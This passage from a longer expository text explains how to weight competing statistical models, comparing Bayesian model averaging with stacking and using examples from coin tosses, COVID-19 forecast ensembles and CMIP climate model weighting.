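With this calculation, people do not need to specify an exact prior. They only have to judge whether their confidence in the safer model is above or below a particular figure, though they can reasonably disagree when that figure is near 50%. They also need to agree on an estimate of the losses, which for an unprecedented disaster may be as uncertain as the probability. With many models, the single threshold becomes a boundary between combinations of weights, which is harder to explain and judge.

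### Looking for observations on which the models disagree

More data of the same kind may be nearly useless, as the 330-year wait shows, so it is often better to look for another quantity that the models predict differently. Suppose the two disaster models also predict near misses, with an annual chance of 2% under the safer model and 20% under the riskier one. Each year without a near miss would multiply the odds on the safer model by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.22, and the Bayes factor would reach 20 after about 15 years. Thirty such years would give a factor of about 440, which would raise the analyst's probability for the safer model from 10% to 98%.

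The gain from using near misses depends on how they are linked to disasters. If the riskier model's supporters can say afterwards that disasters of this kind come without warning, the absence of near misses is not evidence about the disaster rate. Each model's supporters therefore have to state its prediction before anyone looks at the record. Both models may also be wrong about the link, since it is part of their structure.

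Climate researchers have made progress by combining different kinds of observation. In *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity* (2006), Annan and Hargreaves used this approach and found less than a 5% probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. The calculation multiplies the likelihoods from each line of evidence, and the IPCC warned that the result may be overconfident unless the lines are independent or the analyst accounts for their dependence.

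Further evidence has not ended the dispute. Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* describes a 2020 assessment in which a large group of scientists combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and the distant past. Their 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Lewis combined the evidence again under his own assumptions and put the middle two-thirds of the probability between 1.75 and 2.7 °C. The two ranges overlap only between 2.6 and 2.7 °C, but the disagreement is much smaller than the earlier one between upper limits of 3.5 and 14.2 °C.

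### Fixing priors by convention

If studies use the same prior, differences between their results come from the data and the models. The IPCC took this approach in 2007 when it compared published estimates of climate sensitivity, putting them all on a uniform prior that stopped at 10 °C. This made the comparison fairer, but the IPCC acknowledged that the cut-off affected the medians and upper limits of studies that had originally used a wider range.

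Frame and colleagues proposed, as a general rule, using a uniform prior on whichever quantity the analyst wants to estimate. In *Comment on Frame et al* (2006), Annan shows that this rule gives contradictory results. Suppose an observation puts a positive quantity X at 2, give or take 0.5. With a uniform prior on X, the probability that X is greater than 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on X⁴, the probability that X⁴ is greater than 3⁴ is 7.8%. The two claims are equivalent, so they cannot have different probabilities.

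Lewis favours another convention, the Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from how strongly the data respond to each parameter. It gives the same answer whether the analyst works with X or X⁴. On the data that Frame and colleagues used, it also gave nearly the same range for climate sensitivity as a method that uses no prior. That is a good reason to use it when the aim is to report what one data set shows alone. Annan argues that users want an estimate based on everything known, and for that purpose a prior that ignores other evidence is a poor choice. When asked about the method in *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman said he saw no reason to think it was a good idea in any particular example.

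Neither convention gives dependable weights for whole models. For a parameter without natural limits, a Jeffreys prior often has an infinite total, so the marginal likelihood is defined only up to an arbitrary constant. A bounded uniform prior avoids that, but somebody has to choose the bounds. *ELISA* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra that by default gives each parameter a prior that is uniform over its permitted range, either in the parameter itself or in its logarithm. The software also uses this range to limit its search for the best fit, where widening it is usually harmless. But if an analyst calculated marginal likelihoods from these defaults, doubling the range of a parameter with a uniform prior would halve the model's marginal likelihood if the data already constrained that parameter tightly.

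## Weighting models by predictive accuracy when none is true

Minka's example of the three circles showed that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) can settle on one false model even when a blend would predict better. With enough data, it settles on the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and p_k(y) is its probability under model k, the divergence is

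KL(p, p_k) = ∫ p(y) log [p(y) / p_k(y)] dy.

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is the average gap, per observation, between the true distribution's logarithmic score and the model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The logarithm of a Bayes factor is the sum of the differences between two models' logarithmic scores, so each new observation increases it, on average, by the difference between their divergences.

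Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution centred at 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centres, which is 0.08 for the model at 3 and 0.18 for the model at 4. After 100 observations with an average of 3.4, the odds on 3 against 4 are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one. BMA then predicts almost exactly as if the centre were 3. Several other predictions would be closer to the truth, and one would be much further away:

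| Prediction | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|
| Model at 3 alone | 0.080 |
| Model at 4 alone | 0.180 |
| 62% on 3 and 38% on 4 (the best blend) | 0.011 |
| Equal weights on 3 and 4 | 0.016 |
| Equal weights on all eight models | 0.68 |

Even the best blend is slightly too wide, because it mixes two distributions that are each as wide as the true one. But it gives a typical observation about 7% more probability than the model at 3 does.

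### Confident weights on equally wrong models

If two models are equally far from the truth, BMA usually ends up putting almost all the weight on one of them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. Getting 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, puts more than 99% of the weight on the 60% model, though about half on each would seem reasonable. Across many sets of 1,000 tosses, each model's weight lies between 1% and 99% only 27% of the time. With a million tosses, that falls to less than 1% of the time, and chance determines which model gets nearly all the weight.

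A model that is slightly closer to the truth eventually gets nearly all the weight, but this can take a lot of data, and until then the weights can be badly wrong. If the first model's chance of heads is 42% instead of 40%, it is better than the 60% model, but the 60% model still gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses. The risk of such a result is above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

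Evolutionary biologists use the same calculation to infer from DNA how species are related. Each candidate tree comes with a simplified account of how DNA changes over time, so every candidate is wrong in some respect. The first such analysis gave a tree for five species of great apes a probability of 0.9999 based on only 739 DNA sites, and later analyses have often produced near-certain results that contradict each other. To test their explanation for such results, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a known tree of four species and analysed it on the false assumption that all sites change at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99% of the probability in 16.6% of the data sets.

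One defence of the Bayesian method is that the analyst should have put the true model on the list. Adding a fair coin to the two biased ones would solve the first problem. The equivalent for species is to add a tree in which all the branches split at the same moment, but Yang and Zhu point out that this may be biologically implausible and that the results become extremely sensitive to the tree's prior probability. In many other problems, nobody can write down the missing model.

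### Choosing weights for the blend

Stacking does not try to identify a true model. It chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best score on observations held back from the fitting. The analyst fits each model n times, leaving out a different observation each time, and records the probability that the model gave to the missing one. This leave-one-out probability is p(y_i | y_₋ᵢ, M_k), where y_₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i. With the logarithmic score, the stacking weights are those that maximise

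(1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_₋ᵢ, M_k) ],

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Holding each observation back stops a flexible model from getting credit for matching data it has already been fitted to. Refitting every model n times can be slow, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation that usually needs only one fit per model.

The two coin models have no parameters, so neither needs refitting. If w is the weight on the 60% model, the blend gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. For 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the score is highest when this probability equals 0.506, which makes w 0.53. The stacked prediction for the next toss is therefore 50.6% heads, compared with 59.8% from BMA.

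With ample data from the normal distribution centred at 3.4, the stacking weights approach the best blend in the table, which puts 62% on the model centred at 3 and 38% on the one centred at 4. Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times at various sample sizes and found that stacking predicted better than BMA except in extremely small samples. They also compared the methods on regressions in which the largest model was true. Given enough data, stacking put nearly all its weight on that model. BMA did much worse, even though the true model was among the candidates, because of the priors on the regression coefficients.

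The choice of scoring rule matters too. Early versions of stacking combined single-number forecasts to minimise squared error. By this measure, a blend with 66% weight on the model at 1 and 34% on the model at 8 does as well as any other, because its mean is 3.4. But it gives very little probability to values near 3.4, where most outcomes fall. The logarithmic score penalises this because it depends on the probability the blend gave to each outcome.

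Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that stacking weights minimise the analyst's expected loss in large samples if a true model exists, even if nobody can use it directly. The proof doesn't cover M-open problems, which they take to be those where no true model can be conceived, so the case for stacking in those problems rests on how well it performs.

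They also describe a case in which requiring the weights to sum to one is a bad restriction. Suppose two unrelated predictors matter equally, and each of two regressions contains only one of them. Stacking gives each regression a weight of one half, so the combined prediction is half the size it should be. One regression with both predictors would get it right. Yao and colleagues would likewise prefer, in principle, to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and they recommend stacking when that is too difficult.

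### Copies of the same model

In BMA, listing a model twice gives it two shares of the prior probability. Suppose the normal example has 15 observations, again with an average of 3.4. BMA puts 82% of the weight on the model at 3 and 18% on the model at 4. If the list contains ten copies of the model at 4, their combined weight is 69%, even though the data are the same. With enough copies, BMA would predict almost the same as the model at 4 alone. When Yao and colleagues added copies in simulations with 15 observations, BMA's predictions got worse on average, while stacking's predictions did not change apart from small numerical errors.

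Copies don't affect stacking because they don't make any new blend possible. If the best blend has 38% on the model at 4, the analyst can divide the 38% among the copies in any way and get the same score. The weight on an individual copy is therefore arbitrary, and a low stacking weight is not evidence that a model is bad, because the weight may have gone to a similar model.

The Bayesian fix is a dilution prior, which gives less prior probability to models that resemble others on the list. With ten identical copies, each would get a tenth of the original model's prior probability, and their combined weight would return to 18%. Yao and colleagues credit Edward George with developing such priors for linear regression in 2010. Exact copies are easy to handle, but when models are only similar, the analyst has to decide how to measure similarity and how much to reduce each prior. A dilution prior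 also doesn't stop BMA from putting all its weight on the model at 3 as the data accumulate.

### From lists of models to ranges of parameters

Apart from the influence of the prior, BMA weights maximise the weighted average of the models' individual scores, which is highest when the best model has all the weight. Stacking instead maximises the score of the models' weighted average prediction, which can be higher for a blend than for any one model.

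*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) applies the second approach to the parameters inside a single model, treating each parameter value as a separate candidate. An ordinary Bayesian posterior narrows to one best-fitting value as data accumulate, even if no value fits well. The paper's alternative narrows to one value only if the model is correct. Otherwise it stays spread over the values that together predict best, weighting each roughly by the share of the data it describes best. If the spread stays wide as data accumulate, that is a sign that the model's structure is wrong.

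This type of posterior is harder to compute because it generally has no explicit formula, and the analyst cannot update it from the previous result and a new observation alone. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that can be evaluated at any parameter value, so analysts can use standard sampling methods.

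Another recent method, Large Language Bayes, uses a language model to turn a description of a problem into many small statistical programs, then combines their results with BMA. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA with a form of stacking that discourages weights far from the BMA ones. They asked the language model for 250 programs to predict US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, then fitted the valid programs to 20 counties for each hazard.

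BMA put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program for each hazard. Stacking gave its top program 76% of the weight for hurricanes, 59% for floods and 67% for wildfires. But the two methods' predictions for ten other counties hardly differed. The logarithmic scores (higher is better) were −5.98 for BMA and −6.00 for stacking on hurricanes, and −177.92 and −177.90 on wildfires. For floods, both scored −370.34, although stacking gave 41% of the weight to a second program. The two flood programs may make almost the same predictions, since the researchers removed only duplicates with identical code. More evenly spread weights are therefore not evidence that a method has captured more uncertainty.

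### Weather forecasts and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Weather forecasting suits these methods because it supplies new outcomes every day. Forecasters often run several simulations and use the spread of the results to gauge uncertainty. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, note that this spread tends to be too small. They correct each forecast for its usual bias, put a probability distribution around it, and take a weighted average of the distributions. The spread of the simulations gives only the between-model variance, and the distributions add the within-model variance.

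In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting write that the Bayesian model averaging weights reflect each simulation's relative skill over a training period. Despite its name, the method is in this respect closer to stacking than to a search for the one true model.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts from many research teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week the Hub combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public communications. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble, on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts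 covered 79 weeks from April 2020. The baseline assumed that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a margin of error based on past changes.

Across the 50 states, the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. The best individual model's error was 37% lower, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, and nine of the others did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time, while most individual models' intervals contained it much less often. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time.

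The ensemble did less well when the epidemic changed direction. Most of the models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so combining them did not remove the error. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

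Forecasters have often found that a plain average does as well as, or better than, a combination with carefully estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. A common explanation is that the gain from ideal weights is so small that errors in estimating them can easily cancel it.

For example, suppose two forecasts are unbiased and have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.6, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so the best weights reduce the variance by only 4%. If the analyst's weight is wrong by δ, the variance rises by 2.5δ². Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if their standard error is below 0.1. With normally distributed errors, the analyst needs about 23 past forecasts for estimated weights to do as well as equal weights. An analyst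 with 28 models has 27 weights to estimate instead of one, and the models' relative accuracy may change in the meantime.

Experiments in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) support the point about estimation error. In simulations with ten regression models, stacking predicted substantially worse than two other methods when the sample was very small. Its weights also varied more across simulated data sets than those of Vassend's own method, divergence-based weighting.

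That method first estimates each model's optimism, meaning how much better it scores on the data used to fit it than on new data. The greater a model's optimism, the lower its starting weight. The final weights balance the score of the blend against the KL divergence from the starting weights. With few data, they stay near the starting weights, and as the data accumulate they approach the best blend, as in stacking. The method had the best score on nine of 12 public data sets, but its average score was only slightly better than stacking's (0.337 against 0.341, where lower is better).

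But equal weights can be a poor choice. Vassend also tried equal starting weights and found the predictions were much worse. In the normal example, equal weights on the models at 3 and 4 are almost as good as the best blend, but equal weights on all eight give a divergence of 0.68, more than eight times that of the model at 3 alone. A plain average works well when somebody has already removed the poor models, or when the models' errors tend to cancel out.

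### When there are no outcomes to score

Stacking needs many scored outcomes of the kind being forecast. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation to the leave-one-out scores was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, and unprecedented events provide no positive cases. In the earlier example of two disaster models with annual risks of 0.1% and 1%, stacking puts all the weight on the 0.1% model after thirty years without a disaster, because the blend with the lowest risk scores highest. It would have done the same after one year without a disaster. If a disaster happened in the thirty-first year, all the weight would move to the 1% model.

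By comparison, BMA and Vassend's method would both give the safer model about 57% of the weight after the thirty quiet years if the two models started with equal weights. That is more sensible than 100%, but the figure depends mostly on the starting weights.

Stacking weights based on more frequent events, such as near misses, help only if a model's accuracy on those events carries over to the disaster. Accuracy did not carry over reliably even within the COVID-19 forecasts, which all concerned deaths from one disease in one country. Cramer and colleagues found that different models were most accurate in different phases of the pandemic.

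## How climate science builds and weights its ensembles

Unlike weather forecasters, climate scientists can score their models only on the past, because the warming they want to predict is decades away. The case for weighting climate models by skill therefore depends on whether a model that simulates the observed climate well also predicts future warming well.

### Three kinds of ensemble

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, separate three sources of uncertainty in climate projections: future greenhouse gas emissions, the climate's own fluctuations (internal variability), and differences in how models respond to the same emissions. Researchers isolate the uncertainty about emissions by running every model under the same fixed scenarios. Internal variability is aleatory, and the differences between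 models reflect structural uncertainty. Researchers use different kinds of ensemble to study these last two.

An initial-condition ensemble repeats one model from slightly different starting states. *An investigation of weighting schemes suitable for incorporating large ensembles* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 50 runs in which some members differed only by 10⁻¹³ in atmospheric temperature in 1940. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the runs soon drift apart, and their spread measures internal variability but not whether the model's equations are right.

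A perturbed-parameter ensemble keeps one model's equations and varies the numbers in them, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall through clouds. Climate models need many such numbers because clouds and turbulence are too small for their grids to resolve. The spread of these runs reflects parameter uncertainty.

A multi-model ensemble combines models built by different groups. The models may solve the equations of motion differently, or represent clouds and soils with different formulas, so this is the only kind of ensemble that samples structural uncertainty. Merrifield and colleagues compared 88 runs from 40 model set-ups with three large single-model ensembles, using winter temperatures in northern Europe and summer temperatures in the Mediterranean. The multi-model ensemble had the widest spread in both cases.

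### The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project

Most multi-model climate studies use the archive of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Modelling centres around the world run the same CMIP experiments with the same inputs, so that differences in the results come from the models. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) note in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* that the IPCC's reports rely on these projections.

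Researchers call the CMIP archive an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever models the centres were able to contribute. Nobody has defined a population of possible climate models from which to sample at random, so a range that covers 90% of the models need not have a 90% chance of containing the truth. Some models are also closely related, because centres share code and may submit several versions of their own model.

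The project is now in its seventh phase, CMIP7, which started slowly. Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute. In February 2026 the organisers recommended that centres using the supplied historical ozone data rerun their simulations if possible, because the data contained a fault. input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026), a notice about the models' input data, reported that around 14 centres intended to provide their first scenario results by 1 July. *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), from the project's office, CMIP IPO, announced on 4 June that the archive was ready to accept data, though the first data had yet to appear. Recent weighting studies still use the previous phase, CMIP6.

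### Two readings of the spread

To turn an ensemble's spread into a probability, an analyst has to assume how the models relate to the truth. Under the truth-centred reading, each model's result is the truth plus an independent error. Under the exchangeable reading, the truth and the models' results are all draws from the same distribution, so the truth is no more likely to lie near the centre than any one model's result is.

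These readings imply very different errors for the ensemble mean. Suppose 25 models have a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the truth-centred reading is correct, the models' errors largely cancel, and the mean is typically off by 1/√25, or 0.2 °C. With 100 models, it would be off by 0.1 °C. If the exchangeable reading is correct, the mean is typically off by √(1 + 1/25), or 1.02 °C, and adding models can never bring this below their standard deviation of 1 °C. The mean is still a better estimate than a single model, which is typically off by √2, or 1.41 °C.

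A rank histogram can test the two readings against observations. For each measured quantity, such as average rainfall at one place, the analyst sorts the models' values together with the observed value and notes the observation's rank. With 20 models there are 21 possible ranks. Under the exchangeable reading, every rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks over many quantities should be flat, and the observation should fall outside the ensemble 2 times in 21. Under the truth-centred reading, with symmetric errors, each model is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the observation should nearly always rank near the middle and fall outside the ensemble only about twice in a million. A U-shaped histogram suggests that the ensemble is too narrow, and a dome-shaped one that it is too wide.

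In 2010 James Annan and Julia Hargreaves applied this test to CMIP3, an earlier phase of the project. The histograms were fairly flat, with signs that the ensemble was slightly too wide, and they were incompatible with the truth-centred reading. This supports treating the spread as a rough measure of uncertainty, at least for the present climate. The support is weaker for projections, because modellers adjust their models to match present observations and cannot do so for 2100.

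### One model, one vote

Climate scientists usually combine models by giving each the same weight, a practice known as "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues listed four assumptions behind it: that the models are reasonably independent, that they are equally plausible, that they are distributed around reality, and that their range represents what scientists believe the uncertainty to be. An ensemble of opportunity does not guarantee any of these.

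The assumption that runs are independent can fail badly when an ensemble includes many runs of the same model. Merrifield and colleagues added 200 runs from three models to their 88 multi-model runs. If every run had equal weight, the added runs would carry 69% of the total, and the spread would mostly reflect those three models' internal variability. Giving each model equal weight and dividing it among that model's runs reduced the added runs' share to less than 10%. This corrects for repeated runs of one model, but models that share code still count separately.

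Models also differ in how well they simulate the observed climate. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes standard tests for climate models, states that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence that it is not the best choice. It adds that researchers have not agreed on how to use present-day observations to constrain projections more broadly.

### Weighting by skill and independence

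Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, developed model weights for the fourth US National Climate Assessment. They wanted the result to change as little as possible if someone added a duplicate of an existing model, or a model that simulated the climate poorly. BMA can reduce the weight of a poor model but does not discount duplicates.

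Knutti and colleagues used a closely related formula, and Brunner and colleagues applied an updated version to CMIP6. The weight of model i, before rescaling so that the weights sum to one, is

w_i = exp[−(D_i/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp[−(S_ij/σ_S)²]).

D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, based on differences between maps of quantities such as temperature and air pressure. The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and falls towards zero as the distance grows. S_ij is the distance between models i and j. Each near-copy of model i adds almost 1 to the denominator, and each very different model adds almost nothing, so having one near-copy roughly halves a model's weight. The width σ_D sets how quickly the numerator falls with distance from the observations, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as near-copies.

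Suppose models A and B are twins that predict 5 °C of warming, and model C is unrelated and predicts 3 °C. The twins are σ_D from the observations, and C is half as far. C is 2σ_S from each twin, which adds exp(−4), or 0.02, to the denominators.

| Model | Warming | Numerator | Denominator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 °C | 0.37 | 2.02 | 16% |
| B | 5 °C | 0.37 | 2.02 | 16% |
| C | 3 °C | 0.78 | 1.04 | 67% |

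With equal weights, the average warming is 4.33 °C. Correcting only for the twins lowers it to 4.01 °C, and also weighting by skill lowers it to 3.65 °C. Halving the width σ_D gives C 95% of the weight and lowers the average to 3.10 °C, while doubling it raises the average to 3.92 °C.

Brunner and colleagues chose σ_D by treating each model in turn as if it were the real climate. They used the strongest weighting with which 80% of these stand-ins still fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections, because anything stronger would have made the projections overconfident. They chose σ_S using repeated runs of the same model, which show how much two copies can differ through internal variability alone. The independence correction has no effect if σ_S is too small, because the formula then treats near-copies as independent, or if it is too large, because the formula then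 treats every model as a copy of every other.

In the US assessment, weighting had only a moderate effect on projected temperature and rainfall. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this partly to a trade-off between skill and uniqueness, which meant the two corrections tended to offset each other. Stronger weighting for skill had a larger effect on apparent confidence in the ensemble's patterns of change.

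### The CMIP6 models that warm too fast

Several CMIP6 models simulated considerably more warming than most of their CMIP5 predecessors. This mattered for policy because an equal-weight average would raise projected warming even if those models were wrong.

Brunner and colleagues applied the formula to 129 runs from 33 CMIP6 models. They measured skill by comparing the simulations with temperature and pressure records from 1980 to 2014, giving half the weight to the warming trend and half to geographical patterns and year-to-year variability. Under a very-high-emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C and narrowed the 66% range by about 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. Under a low-emissions scenario, it lowered the average by 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C, and narrowed the range by 24%. Dingley and colleagues report that the designers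 of the CMIP7 scenarios consider emissions as high as those in the first scenario implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

The average fell because fast-warming models received low weights. A model's transient climate response is its warming at the time when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled in concentration. Every model with a transient response above 2.5 °C received less than an equal share of the weight. The best-performing model received about four times an equal share, and the three worst each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Weighting for independence had a smaller effect on most models, but it more than doubled the weight of MIROC6, a Japanese model with few close relatives in the archive.

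Watson-Parris and colleagues note that the IPCC's 2021 report used observations to constrain its ranges for global surface temperature, ocean heat uptake and sea-level rise. The report did not take its warming range directly from the CMIP6 spread. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, explain that the IPCC based its estimate of the transient response on expert judgement about several lines of evidence. The IPCC's 66% ranges were 1.4 to 2.2 °C for the transient response, well below the fastest-warming models, and 2.5 to 4.0 °C for climate sensitivity.

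This approach uses evidence that no model ensemble contains, but it makes the contribution of expert judgement hard to check. Weighting models to match the IPCC's ranges does not solve that problem. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which Massoud and colleagues searched thousands of combinations of model weights for those that best reproduced the ranges. The resulting weights can make other projections consistent with the IPCC's judgement, but they can't serve as independent evidence for it.

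### Bayesian model averaging on CMIP6

In a study published in August 2026, Jiang and colleagues applied BMA to 37 CMIP6 models to estimate how much the world warms for each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. This ratio is useful because warming rises almost linearly with cumulative emissions. They took the model weights directly from observed temperatures.

The method fits a straight line to each model's simulated temperatures and measures how far the observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024 depart from it, allowing for the tendency of one warm year to follow another. A model's weight is proportional to the mean squared error of its line raised to the power of −4.5, where 4.5 is half the number of years. Doubling a model's squared error divides its weight by about 23. With only nine observations, no single model received most of the weight. The highest weight was 11%, and seven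 models received almost nothing.

The combined estimate was 0.58 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.79 °C, compared with the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45 °C. Jiang and colleagues give the IPCC's 90% interval as 0.27 to 0.63 °C and its standard deviation as 0.18 °C. In a normal distribution, those limits are one standard deviation either side of the mean and contain only about 68% of the probability. The 90% interval would be about 0.15 to 0.75 °C, so the BMA interval is narrower than the IPCC's, although the published limits make it look wider. Combined with projected emissions, the BMA estimate gives median warming of 2.67 °C by 2100, compared with 2.39 °C using the IPCC's distribution.

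Surprisingly, Jiang and colleagues report that their projections are also higher than those of the unweighted CMIP6 ensemble, whereas the weights of Brunner and colleagues lowered projected warming. The two studies scored the models on different periods and quantities. Jiang and colleagues used only global temperature over nine years, a period short enough that internal variability could considerably affect which models fit best. They also grouped repeated runs of the same model but did not discount related models, so closely named pairs such as EC-Earth3 and EC-Earth3-Veg count as two models.

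The paper tested the method by ending the fitting period in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and predicting temperatures up to 2024. It reported that the predictions followed the observations well and that the intervals had appropriate coverage. These forecasts reach only three to six years ahead, so they are a weak test of projections for 2100. In a second test, the method reproduced temperatures from 1961 to 2014 using weights based on 2016–2024, but modellers already knew the earlier record when they developed the models.

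Jiang and colleagues attribute 43% of the variance in projected warming by 2100 to parameter uncertainty, 36% to emissions and 21% to remaining fluctuations. The parameter is the slope of warming against emissions, and its variance includes the differences between the models' slopes, so much of what they call parameter uncertainty may be structural.

### Whether skill on the past carries over to the future

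The best evidence that a model's skill at reproducing past climate matters for its projections comes from the observed warming trend. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that, across CMIP6 models, the trend from 1970 to 2014 is well correlated with projected warming, so models that warmed too fast in the recent past tend to project the most warming. This is physically expected because the same response to greenhouse gases drives both past and projected warming.

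The correlation is weaker evidence for any single model. Brunner and colleagues found that the trend varied about as much between runs of the same model as between different models. A model could therefore match the observed trend by luck, so they also scored geographical patterns and variability. But those measures are less closely related to future warming. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite earlier findings that model rankings varied considerably between climate variables and that present-day skill was only weakly related to the size of projected changes.

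A perfect-model test lets researchers evaluate a weighting method without waiting for 2100. They choose one model to stand in for the real climate, weight the other models by how well they match its simulated past, and compare the weighted projection with its simulated future. Brunner and colleagues used 27 older CMIP5 models as stand-ins and weighted the CMIP6 models, excluding each stand-in's direct relatives. They scored the projections with a measure that favors those with more probability near the outcome. Weighting improved the median score by 12% to 22%, depending on the period and the scenario. In about 15% of cases it made the projection worse, by up to about 25%.

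Weighting failed, for example, when the stand-in was the model MIROC-ESM. Matching its simulated past gave more weight to models that warm slowly, which lowered the projection, but MIROC-ESM went on to warm more than the unweighted average. For some other stand-ins, weighting helped under one emissions scenario or in one period and hurt in another. The test also assumes that the real climate behaves like one more model from the collection, as in the exchangeable reading. If every model leaves out the same process, the test can't detect the omission.

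Models can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Aerosols, the fine particles released by burning fuel, have a net cooling effect that has offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. A model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can reproduce the temperature record about as well as one with low sensitivity and weak cooling, yet their projections of later warming can differ, as the predictions of the Challenger regressions did.

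More recent observations help tell these explanations apart. Watson-Parris and colleagues used a simple climate model with uncertain sensitivity and aerosol cooling, and treated a run of a much more detailed model as the truth. With data up to 2014, the projections for 2050 spanned almost 1 °C. Adding data for 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance and moved the estimate towards the warming in the detailed run. Nearly all the information came from how much warmer the decade was than the earlier period, because the trend within the decade was too noisy to add much.

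That result shows that the recent record can narrow an estimate of global warming in an idealised case with one stand-in for the truth. It does not show that the models that score best on recent observations will be the most accurate for 2050, a link that Watson-Parris and colleagues treat as a working hypothesis. A single global temperature can help reject a model that is clearly inconsistent with it, but it cannot reliably rank the rest.

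The decade after 2014 is unusually useful for testing CMIP6 models because their historical simulations end in that year and modellers tuned them to earlier observations. CMIP7's historical simulations run to the end of 2021, so its modellers could also tune to much of that decade, which would leave fewer years for an independent test.

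## Agreement among models that share assumptions

Thirty climate models may give similar answers because they are all nearly right, or because they all make the same simplification, such as leaving out a process. The results look the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know how strongly the models' errors are correlated to judge how much evidence the agreement provides.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

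Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors is N terms of s² plus N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of models. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the error in their average:

s² [r + (1 − r)/N].

If the errors were independent, this would be s²/N. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

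N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

Thirty models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent models. Adding models shrinks only the term (1 − r)/N, so the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most 10 independent models.

The spread of the results does not show this. An analyst can split each model's error into a shared part, with variance rs², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)s². Only the individual parts make the models differ. If s is 1 °C and r is 0.5, the thirty estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.71 °C. Someone who assumed independence would calculate a standard error of 0.13 °C for the average, but its typical error is 0.72 °C, more than five times as much. If r rose to 0.9, the spread would fall to 0.32 °C while the typical error of the average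 rose to 0.95 °C. The between-model variance in the mixture formula also leaves out the shared part, because it measures only differences between models.

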